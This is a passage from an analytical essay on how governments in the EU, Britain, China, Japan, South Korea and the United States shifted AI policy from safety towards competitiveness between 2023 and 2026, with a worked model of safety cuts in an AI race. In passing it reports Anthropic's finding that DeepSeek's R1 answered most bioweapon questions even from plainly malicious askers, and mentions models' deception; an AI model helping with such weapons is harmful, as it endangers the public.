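Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that foreigners pay too much attention to what these rules forbid, and that Beijing designed them to be lenient in practice and to signal support for the industry. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, instead describe a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind, as they did after ChatGPT appeared.

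Later decisions give Zhang some support. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In August 2025 it published its "AI Plus" programme to put AI into industry, science, public services and consumer products. It aims for more than 70% of people or organisations to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The programme mentions safety but is mainly a plan for adoption.

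But regulators also added binding rules in those years. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that seems synthetic. The duty to mark content began eleven months before the EU's. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI risk monitoring and ethics into national law for the first time, alongside support for research and computing power. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for companion chatbots that would require a person to take over when a user talks about suicide.

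Officials also enforce the rules. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 offending apps, mini-programs and AI agents in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse.

China seems to have relaxed its rules only in part. It gave developers more freedom inside the laboratory but kept control over what reaches the public. This helps Chinese companies compete without weakening censorship, but it leaves a large gap in frontier safety rules. A Chinese company faces far more detailed rules on political content than on whether its model might act outside human control or help someone make a pathogen. Official guidance issued in September 2025 covers these dangers, but companies don't have to follow it.

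China presented itself abroad as the cooperative power. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for American dominance, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same day, called for open-source sharing, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations, and more work on testing and risk. None of this is binding, and it also serves Chinese interests, since countries that adopt Chinese open-weight models and standards will be more likely to buy Chinese technology.

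### Japan and South Korea

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. Companies have to cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for failing to. Officials can investigate when AI violates people's rights and advise the company responsible. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply.

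Japan's new AI act gives officials slightly more authority than they had before. Japan had never had binding rules for AI developers, preferring guidelines such as the G7's voluntary code, so the act was hardly a retreat from safety.

South Korea used one law to both support and regulate AI. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and almost all of it took effect on 22 January 2026. The government must support research, data centres and small companies. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are using it and label its output. "High-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must have risk management, human oversight and, as far as technically possible, explanations of its results. Developers of the most advanced models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for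 responding to incidents.

South Korea's approach looks much like the EU's, except for the penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a large developer, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. But South Korea's high-impact rules started almost two years before the EU's rules on similar uses will start.

### Comparing duties, dates and money

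| | Main duties for AI developers, December 2026 | When penalties apply | Public money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documentation for general-purpose models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable | Since August 2026 for general-purpose models | €50 billion (February 2025) |
| Britain | No AI-specific safety duties for frontier developers | Not applicable | £2 billion (June 2025) |
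| China | Security assessment, registration, content controls and labels for public services | Since August 2023 | 60 billion yuan for a national AI fund (January 2025) |
| Japan | Cooperation with government measures | No penalties | ¥10 trillion for AI and chips by 2030 (November 2024) |
| South Korea | Labels; risk management for high-impact AI and the largest models | Not before January 2027 | 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026 |

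The spending figures are only a rough guide to ambition. Japan's is about $65 billion, but much of that is for chip factories. South Korea's, about $7 billion, covers a single year and was roughly three times the previous year's budget. China's is a fund of about $8 billion and excludes spending by local governments and state banks, which is probably far larger. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that governments had to choose between rules and investment. The EU promised a lot of money despite imposing the heaviest fines, and Britain promised the least even though it imposed the fewest duties.

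When ministers met at Bletchley in November 2023, China was the only one of these five with binding rules written for generative AI. By December 2026 the EU and South Korea had them too, which a worldwide retreat from AI regulation can't explain.

The dates when these rules take effect make regulators look more active than they have recently been, though, because laws take years to arrive. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and South Korea passed its law that December, both before the Paris summit. Since then, most of the important decisions have delayed or weakened regulation. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, Britain kept putting off its bill, South Korea suspended its fines and China dropped its general AI law from its legislative plan. China's labelling rules and the EU's new bans are the main exceptions. The political mood therefore did change in most of these places, even where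 the number of legal duties was still growing.

Governments differed most in which protections they weakened. Federal reporting duties for frontier models were among the first protections the United States removed. The EU kept its duties for those models on schedule but delayed protections against AI systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. China had no frontier safety duties to remove.

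## Why did governments put competitiveness first?

Several governments began to put competitiveness first too early for Donald Trump's victory in the American election of November 2024 to explain the change. But most of the decisions that weakened or postponed AI rules came after the election, and some governments were partly following Washington.

| Date | Step towards competitiveness | Suggested causes still to come |
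|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China softens its draft rules on generative AI | Draghi report, Trump's election, DeepSeek-R1 |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for general-purpose models | Draghi report, Trump's election, DeepSeek-R1 |
| May 2024 | Ministers at Seoul give innovation its own section | Draghi report, Trump's election, DeepSeek-R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | The market's reaction to DeepSeek-R1 |
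| February 2025 | Paris summit; Brussels drops its liability directive; Britain renames its institute | None |

Of the usual explanations, only rivalry with China, Europe's slow growth, and the commercial rush after ChatGPT's release began early enough to account for the first rows of the table.

### How France changed its mind

France is the best test because its government reversed its position under the same president. Kraus recounts that in spring 2022 France proposed extending the draft AI Act to general-purpose models. Cédric O, then secretary of state for digital affairs, told a conference in New York that year that "we need more regulation", even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's.

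A year later O had changed sides. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023, and O, who had left government, joined as a co-founder and became its main lobbyist. In June the European Parliament voted for obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and Mistral raised €105 million. The company opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". O warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

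Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives dined with President Macron at the Élysée Palace, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another start-up invited to the palace, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that position.

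Within three weeks of signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy were circulating a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn made under pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could endanger the whole EU AI Act.

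Corporate Europe Observatory thinks lobbying by the two start-ups was decisive. The timing fits, but the governments were already receptive. Macron had courted technology start-ups since 2017, and in April 2023, the month Mistral was founded, an internal memo in the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much coverage. The start-ups probably told ministers who already wanted national champions what such companies needed.

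The final act kept binding duties for the most capable models, so the companies didn't get everything they wanted. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, still called the result "perfectly manageable". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, which was awkward because Mistral had argued for European independence. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied. Some people in Brussels suspected that Mistral had been lobbying for Microsoft, but the overlap doesn't prove it.

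### What the American election explains

The election explains most of Washington's reversal. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump repealed it on his first day back in office.

The complaint about left-wing ideas came from the American dispute over bias and speech, which had made many Republicans suspicious of the word "safety". That dispute doesn't explain why Trump also dropped the duty to report large training runs, which had nothing to do with speech. Either the objection about innovation mattered more there, or he dropped the duty because it was part of the same order. The dispute also explains little outside the United States, though it may have influenced Britain's decision to stop its institute working on bias or freedom of speech.

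The election also changed what other governments could expect from Washington. Kraus notes that in February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and other retaliation against foreign policies, such as digital taxes, that hurt American companies. His administration later lobbied against implementing the AI Act. Leaders who were negotiating with Trump over trade and Ukraine had good reason to avoid another quarrel. Britain is the clearest case, since it reportedly delayed its AI bill partly to stay aligned with Washington. The EU fits this explanation less well, because although it postponed its rules on high-risk uses, in August 2026 it gained the power to fine developers of frontier models, most of them American.

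The Americans who changed sides were not all Republicans. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI law in 2024, supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws by the summer of 2025.

### China, and the shock of DeepSeek

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. In his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That year President Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives both examples. But if the rivalry was this strong in 2018, it can't by itself explain why governments took up safety in 2023 and then put competitiveness ahead of it.

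*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the majority. Leach sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three recurring beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values, often in contrast to China's. Democrats held the third belief too. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

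This is good evidence that the language of competition was common in both parties before the 2024 election. It is weaker evidence for Leach's larger claim, that industry witnesses shaped what senators believed, because a transcript can't show where a senator first got an idea. Leach also worked alone, did not count how often each theme came up, and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

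DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics. A week later investors panicked, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". By then Trump had also signed the order that made American dominance the aim of policy, so DeepSeek didn't cause the American reversal, but it made the reversal much easier to defend.

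In March, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 mattered less for its abilities than "as a gauge of the state of this competition", and that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It argued that state AI laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. It asked the federal government to protect companies that joined a voluntary federal testing scheme from state laws on frontier models, such as the one proposed in California's vetoed bill SB 1047.

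A week earlier, Anthropic (2025) had cited the same rival to argue for more government testing. Its staff had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, build up its capacity to test foreign and American models, and tighten export controls. It also said developers should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged.

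Both companies accepted that America was in a race but disagreed about whether oversight would slow it down. Rivalry with China therefore leads to weaker rules only if a government also believes that rules will slow the country down. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it throughout American politics. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

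Abiri, a critic of this view, sometimes makes it look more uniform than it was. For example, the article quotes Anthropic as wanting to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but omits the end of the phrase, "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to buy AI faster, not to drop safety rules.

Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is thinner for China because officials there deliberate in private. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to master advanced chips, but also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that talk of a race may be partly self-fulfilling, because even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea takes hold.

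### What companies spent, and what they got

The money at stake grew quickly. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in early 2023, and global investment in AI companies passed $100 billion in 2024. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Lobbying cost far less. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the combined EU lobbying of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025, or about 0.4% of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, mostly before the election.

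These sums measure how hard companies tried. Comparing what they asked for with what they got is a better test of whether they succeeded. The White House received 10,068 responses when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them. IAPP's *AI in every home* counts about 755 from organisations and nearly all the rest from concerned individuals.

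| Request in March 2025 | Company | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI | Tried repeatedly; Congress had not agreed by December 2026 |
| Rework the safety institute into a single point of contact | OpenAI | Renamed it CAISI and made it industry's main contact |
| Keep the safety institute and its testing agreements | Anthropic | Kept the testing, dropped "safety" from the name |
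| Keep Biden's three-tier rule on chip exports, with changes | OpenAI | Cancelled the rule in May 2025 |
| Tighten that rule | Anthropic | Cancelled the rule in May 2025 |
| Restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | Restricted them in April, allowed them again by August |

OpenAI and Google also wanted the right to train models on copyrighted work. Andrews reports in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* that newspaper owners and people in Hollywood objected. The published plan left the subject out.

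The record is mixed, and even the matches between the plan and the companies' requests are weaker evidence of company influence than they seem. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. But OpenAI opened its letter by quoting an order that Trump had signed seven weeks earlier, and Anthropic also began by praising American "dominance". Companies ask for what they think they can get, so the White House also influenced what they asked for.

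Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined whether companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The researchers concluded that there was little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

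The study covers only written comments, and only consultations that led to some government response, so it would have missed private lobbying such as a dinner at the Élysée. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78% of senior European Commission officials' meetings about AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Lobbying probably had the most effect through private access, where outsiders have the least evidence.

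### Europe's slow growth

Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi for his report on competitiveness in September 2023, two months before France's reversal became public. Draghi delivered it a year later. He reported that the gap between European and American output, measured at constant prices, had doubled from about 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. He blamed the gap mainly on weak productivity, which he attributed largely to Europe's small technology sector. About 70% of the leading AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. Draghi called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year and complained that the EU had around 100 laws on technology.

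Draghi's report was more influential than most such reports because it gave Brussels a reason to simplify its rules that did not depend on Trump or any one company. The clearest link to policy came in September 2025, when Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying them. It had other reasons, including missing technical standards, but Draghi had made a delay easier to defend.

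Slow growth can't have started the change, though. Europe had been falling behind for two decades, and during that time the Commission proposed the AI Act and Parliament made it stricter. People began to cite growth in debates about AI rules only once AI looked like a source of it. On Mistral AI's website, Mensch warns that Europe's technology gap threatens economic decline and "strategic weakness", and presents AI as the chance to catch up.

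### Had the danger passed?

By early 2025 nobody had used AI to cause a catastrophe, and more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT. Politicians may reasonably have concluded that the warnings of 2023 were exaggerated.

Two years without a visible AI disaster gave officials reason to worry somewhat less, but not to stop worrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official began by thinking two views equally likely. On the first, frontier AI was very dangerous, with a 20% chance of a visible disaster each year, and on the second the chance was 1%. Two years without a disaster would have a 64% probability on the first view and 98% on the second, so the official should lower the probability of the dangerous view from 50% to about 40%. The absence of disasters with older models is also weak evidence about much stronger ones.

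The people who tested models were still worried. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in its newest model's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. At the Paris summit, the French organisers made the new *International AI Safety Report* one of many side events. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, thought this was a dangerous mistake, but saw the summit as a temporary swing in mood. Wildeford argued that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022 and would probably change again in 2026.

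Few leaders said openly that they now thought the risk was lower, which makes this explanation hard to test. Changes in how AI executives wrote offer some indirect evidence. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scored 14 texts by seven executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025, for excessive trust in technology. It gave each sentence that fitted the doctrine one or two points, depending on how central the idea was, and converted the total to a rate per 1,000 words. For example, a 2,000-word text with six two-point sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress and four one-point sentences that put efficiency first would earn 16 points, or 8 per 1,000 words. The final score subtracts points for sentences that push the other way, such as those that acknowledge a risk.

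Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Google's Sundar Pichai, for example, argued in 2020 that AI needed regulation, and in 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, that policy should address risks without "stymying innovation". But each author's trend rests on only two texts. If every author had been equally likely to score higher or lower in the later one, at least five of the seven would still have scored higher 23% of the time. The most sceptical texts, including one by Dario Amodei, also date from after ChatGPT's release. Pérez-Urbina therefore describes polarisation as well as a general rise, and warns that authors adapt what they write to the occasion.

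*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that use of the word "safety" on OpenAI's website rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, often in phrases about risk and governance. This doesn't fit a simple turn away from safety, since the company was still using the word heavily just before many governments began to avoid it. However, a word count can't show whether safety was a priority or a public relations effort.

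### Were governments following voters?

Some polls suggest that the public became more hopeful about AI. Kraus cites Ipsos surveys in which the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10 percentage points in France and Germany and by 4 in the United States.

But people can like AI products and still want rules for them. Pew found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. When Gallup asked Americans to choose in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose the rules. In Britain, a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute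 found that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier.

Governments took up safety in 2023 as public concern rose, but concern had hardly fallen when they moved on, so they were not following voters on regulation. They may have judged, probably correctly, that few people would change their vote over it. A minister who delayed an AI bill in 2025 risked little at the next election, but could expect bad headlines within a week of losing a large data centre to another country.

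### The start, the speed and the spread

The shift began more with commercial interests than with Trump. ChatGPT convinced governments that AI was worth competing for, and start-ups such as Mistral gave European ministers a domestic reason to resist rules. France switched from wanting stricter rules to wanting weaker ones after ChatGPT and Mistral appeared. Fear of China and worry about growth made the case against strict rules easier to accept, but both concerns had existed for years while Europe was writing stricter laws.

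The American election best explains why policy shifted so quickly. Had Trump lost, Biden's executive order on AI would probably have stayed in force for some time, and Britain would have had less reason to hold back its AI bill. France would still have hosted a summit about opportunity, since it started planning one well before Americans voted.

The priority on competitiveness spread for different reasons in different places. American pressure is most visible in British policy, and Draghi's influence in EU policy. Japan had always preferred guidelines, and China had eased its draft rules in 2023. Governments also reacted to one another, since each large investment announcement made governments with nothing to announce look slow.

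Nobody can say how much each cause contributed in early 2025, because they arrived almost together. Between 20 January and 11 February, Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell sharply, France announced €109 billion of investment and the Commission gave up its liability directive. The effect of lobbying is just as hard to separate from that of conviction, since a minister who already believes in national champions will agree with a company that asks for help. A researcher trying to isolate Washington's influence would need to study a country with its own frontier developers and little to lose from a trade dispute with the United States. China comes closest, but it had begun easing its rules before the US election.

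## Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

Politicians who cite China as a reason to oppose safety rules assume that a country can keep a lead in AI once it has one, that rules slow its developers enough to matter, and that the time gained by dropping the rules is worth more than the harm they would have prevented. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, breaks the argument into these three premises and rejects them all.

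A one-month delay hardly matters to a country with a five-year lead, but it erases a third of a three-month lead. Evidence that leads in AI are short therefore weakens the case for pursuing one, but it also means that every delay matters more.

### Can a leader stay ahead?

The best reasons to expect a lasting lead are money, chips and customers. OpenAI has estimated that a five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion, which very few rivals can afford. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers. Firms that have built their work around one company's products seldom switch. This helps suppliers such as Microsoft, which has more than 400 million paid Office subscriptions, sell AI to their existing customers.

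Abiri replies that know-how spreads too fast for these advantages to last, and cites the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models' test scores. It spreads when developers publish model weights and researchers change jobs, and through theft, as when hackers stole internal details from OpenAI in 2023. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a case for cooperation between the superpowers that Abiri quotes, adds that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that competition in AI has no finish line.

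This evidence shows that leads are short, but China's lag has held fairly steady at three to four months. A country that stays three months ahead for years has a durable lead, even though rivals soon match each of its models.

A defender can also argue that a few months will matter far more if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research goes ten times faster once models reach a certain level, and that the leader gets there three months before its rival. In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. The rival then speeds up too and is still three months behind, but the gap in ability is now ten times as large.

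The reply is serious, but it rests on a forecast, since nobody has measured a tenfold speed-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was about twofold, which would make a three-month lead equal to six months of progress at the earlier pace. Theft could also erase the advantage, because a rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of all that research at once. Even a large lead in AI may not bring dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent system.

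### How much do rules slow developers down?

The best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act date from 2021, and they disagree. The European Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and verifying compliance to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, predicted that it would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It counted extra overhead on all AI spending, although the act's expensive duties cover only high-risk systems. Neither estimate is much help in judging the cost for frontier models, because lawmakers had not yet written the chapter that covers them.

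Delayed launches are better evidence that rules can slow companies down. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the US and UK in March 2023 but in the EU only in July. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, eighteen months after its American launch. In both cases the main obstacle was data protection law, not AI safety law. The products also already existed, so the companies lost European customers and feedback for a while but could keep developing their models.

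China is a closer comparison because its rules cover generative AI and bind its own developers at home. Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while regulators assessed its security. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork. Chinese developers did most of their catching up while these rules were in force. This is decent evidence that pre-release checks need not stop a country from gaining ground, though China exempts work inside the laboratory.

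The investment data don't support either side well. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets rests on a survey that asked institutional investors about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Light regulation can't fully explain the American total, since Britain had no AI law either and attracted only $4.5 billion. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

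Abiri relies most on other industries, where researchers have had longer to study the effects of rules.

| Rules | Finding | How well it transfers to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| American drug approval | Median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms from 1992 onwards | Well on deadlines and staffing, but ten months is still far longer than the American lead |
| American banking (Dodd-Frank Act) | Costs rose by over $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most | Better to broad product rules than to duties on a few giants |
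| British financial "sandbox", where firms test products under supervision | Participants raised 15% more funding | Poorly, because it eased entry to an industry that already had strict rules |
| Environmental standards | Abiri's sources range from small effects on competitiveness to gains in productivity | Partly, since such rules steer research towards what they reward |

The drug figures show a problem with Abiri's claim that the trade-off between safety and speed is "illusory". Regulators became much faster, which is a good argument for giving them enough staff and fixed deadlines. But if AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost sevenfold in 9.9 months. A review of that length would be a serious setback for a developer that couldn't use its model in the meantime.

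Environmental rules are a more encouraging precedent, but they support a narrower conclusion. Emissions limits give a car maker a reason to invent a cleaner car. Similarly, a developer that must show its model is safe has a reason to invent better tests and safeguards, but that doesn't mean it will build more capable models sooner. Abiri also cites IBM's report that better data governance cut its time for clearing outside data by 58%, but IBM was describing its own programme, which no law had required.

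Duties on a few frontier developers should cost much less than the AI Act's rules for hiring software or medical devices. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that duties based on training compute affect only a handful of companies, which carry out training runs that large once or twice a year, and that compliance costs a small fraction of what development costs. This is plausible, since a company with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for the full duties, could employ 20 compliance staff at $500,000 each for 2% of that revenue.

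Time is a bigger concern than money for these companies. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident needn't delay a model. Belfield also suggests that governments might eventually approve large training runs in advance, and thinks this would add little because companies already assess the risks. That seems too optimistic, because a company can do its own assessment alongside other work but has to wait for a regulator's permission. The proposal also assumes that training compute will keep driving progress, and Belfield concedes that major algorithmic improvements would weaken it. This weakness is already visible in Anthropic's recent models, most of which fall below the usual American compute threshold.

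### What is the extra speed worth?

Some defenders say a stronger country can deter its rivals without fighting. OpenAI's Sam Altman has framed AI as a contest of values that democracies need to win. A lead could also help with defence, because a country whose models find software flaws first has time to fix them in its own systems before anyone else can exploit them.

In a 2024 passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. This is a reason to build a lead, but the safety benefit depends on the government being willing to give up part of it. A government that treats every delay as a defeat will never get that benefit.

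Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead this way, and that China would let the United States reach superintelligence unopposed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race is self-defeating, because the more decisive superintelligence looks, the more reason a rival has to attack before the leader gets it. That danger may be smaller than it sounds, because many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over data centres.

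Abiri's main objection is that speed without safeguards spreads danger along with capability. If rivals and criminals can copy or steal a model within months, a country that rushed to build it has also sped up its enemies' progress. This argument is most convincing for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. However, the article wrongly describes a leak of Llama 3. Meta published those weights itself, and the footnote refers to a 2023 leak of the first LLaMA.

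A defender may answer that researchers need the newest models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri replies that researchers already have such models and still struggle with deception and other faults. They may still learn things from stronger models that they couldn't learn from weaker ones, but a rule about public release wouldn't stop a company's own safety staff from using those models.

Another reply is that rivals can use a careful country's safety discoveries for free while they race ahead. Abiri answers with historical cases, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let defensive research continue while stigmatising offensive programmes. But that treaty also bound rivals, so it is better evidence for shared restraint than for restraint by one country. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed on strict containment for experiments with recombinant DNA, and by 2008 nobody had reported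 a public health hazard from the work. But those biologists faced far less commercial pressure than AI companies do.

Evidence about compliance costs can't settle this premise, which also depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. A government might think losing the race would be a tenth as bad as losing control of AI. If a precaution lowers the risk of losing control by one percentage point, that government should drop it only if doing so raises the chance of winning by more than ten points. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, any increase above one point is enough.

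### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how much safety several teams give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

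A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that don't know their own capability or each other's. Suppose both have chosen safety s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/m. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which costs ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

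s × e/m = 1/2, so s = m/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

This agrees with the paper's general formula for n teams, m/(en), with n set to 2. (The paper writes μ for m.)

| m | e | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

When m is small, the teams must be close in capability, so a small cut in safety is enough to overtake a better team. Suppose m = 0.2 and e = 1, and both teams start out completely safe. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it is practically certain to win, because the other can't be more than 0.2 better, and its expected value rises to 0.8. The other team has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both reach a safety level of 0.1, where each has an expected value of 0.05.

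Disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. With m = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67% if they learn everyone's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Rules that make companies disclose what their models can do could therefore increase the danger, though this doesn't apply to disclosing precautions.

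Armstrong and colleagues get these results by assuming that there is one prize, that every cut in safety increases speed, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that nobody can make or enforce an agreement. Real developers sell competing products for years, and a visible accident can ruin a company. AI Impacts, a research group, adds that the many people building AI very fast may be making a mistake, so their speed doesn't prove that going fast is in their interest.

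In the model, a law that holds both teams to complete safety removes the risk, and each team still wins half the time. The paper doesn't cover a law that binds only one team, but its assumptions imply that with m = 0.2 and e = 1, the other team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.85, and it wins 97% of the time. The regulated team almost certainly loses the race, as opponents of regulation would predict. But the chance of disaster falls from 90% to 15%, because a rival that is well ahead has no reason to take as much risk.

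Whether the regulated team is better off depends on how much the teams mind losing (e). At e = 1, its expected value falls from 0.05 to about 0.03. At e = 0.5, it rises from 0.15 to about 0.50, because the team usually loses to a much more careful winner. A real rival might not become more careful. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that, in a later model by Stafford and colleagues, investing in safety can even increase the risk by encouraging teams to deploy immature systems sooner. Stafford and colleagues also found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous.

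### Are the United States and China in such a race?

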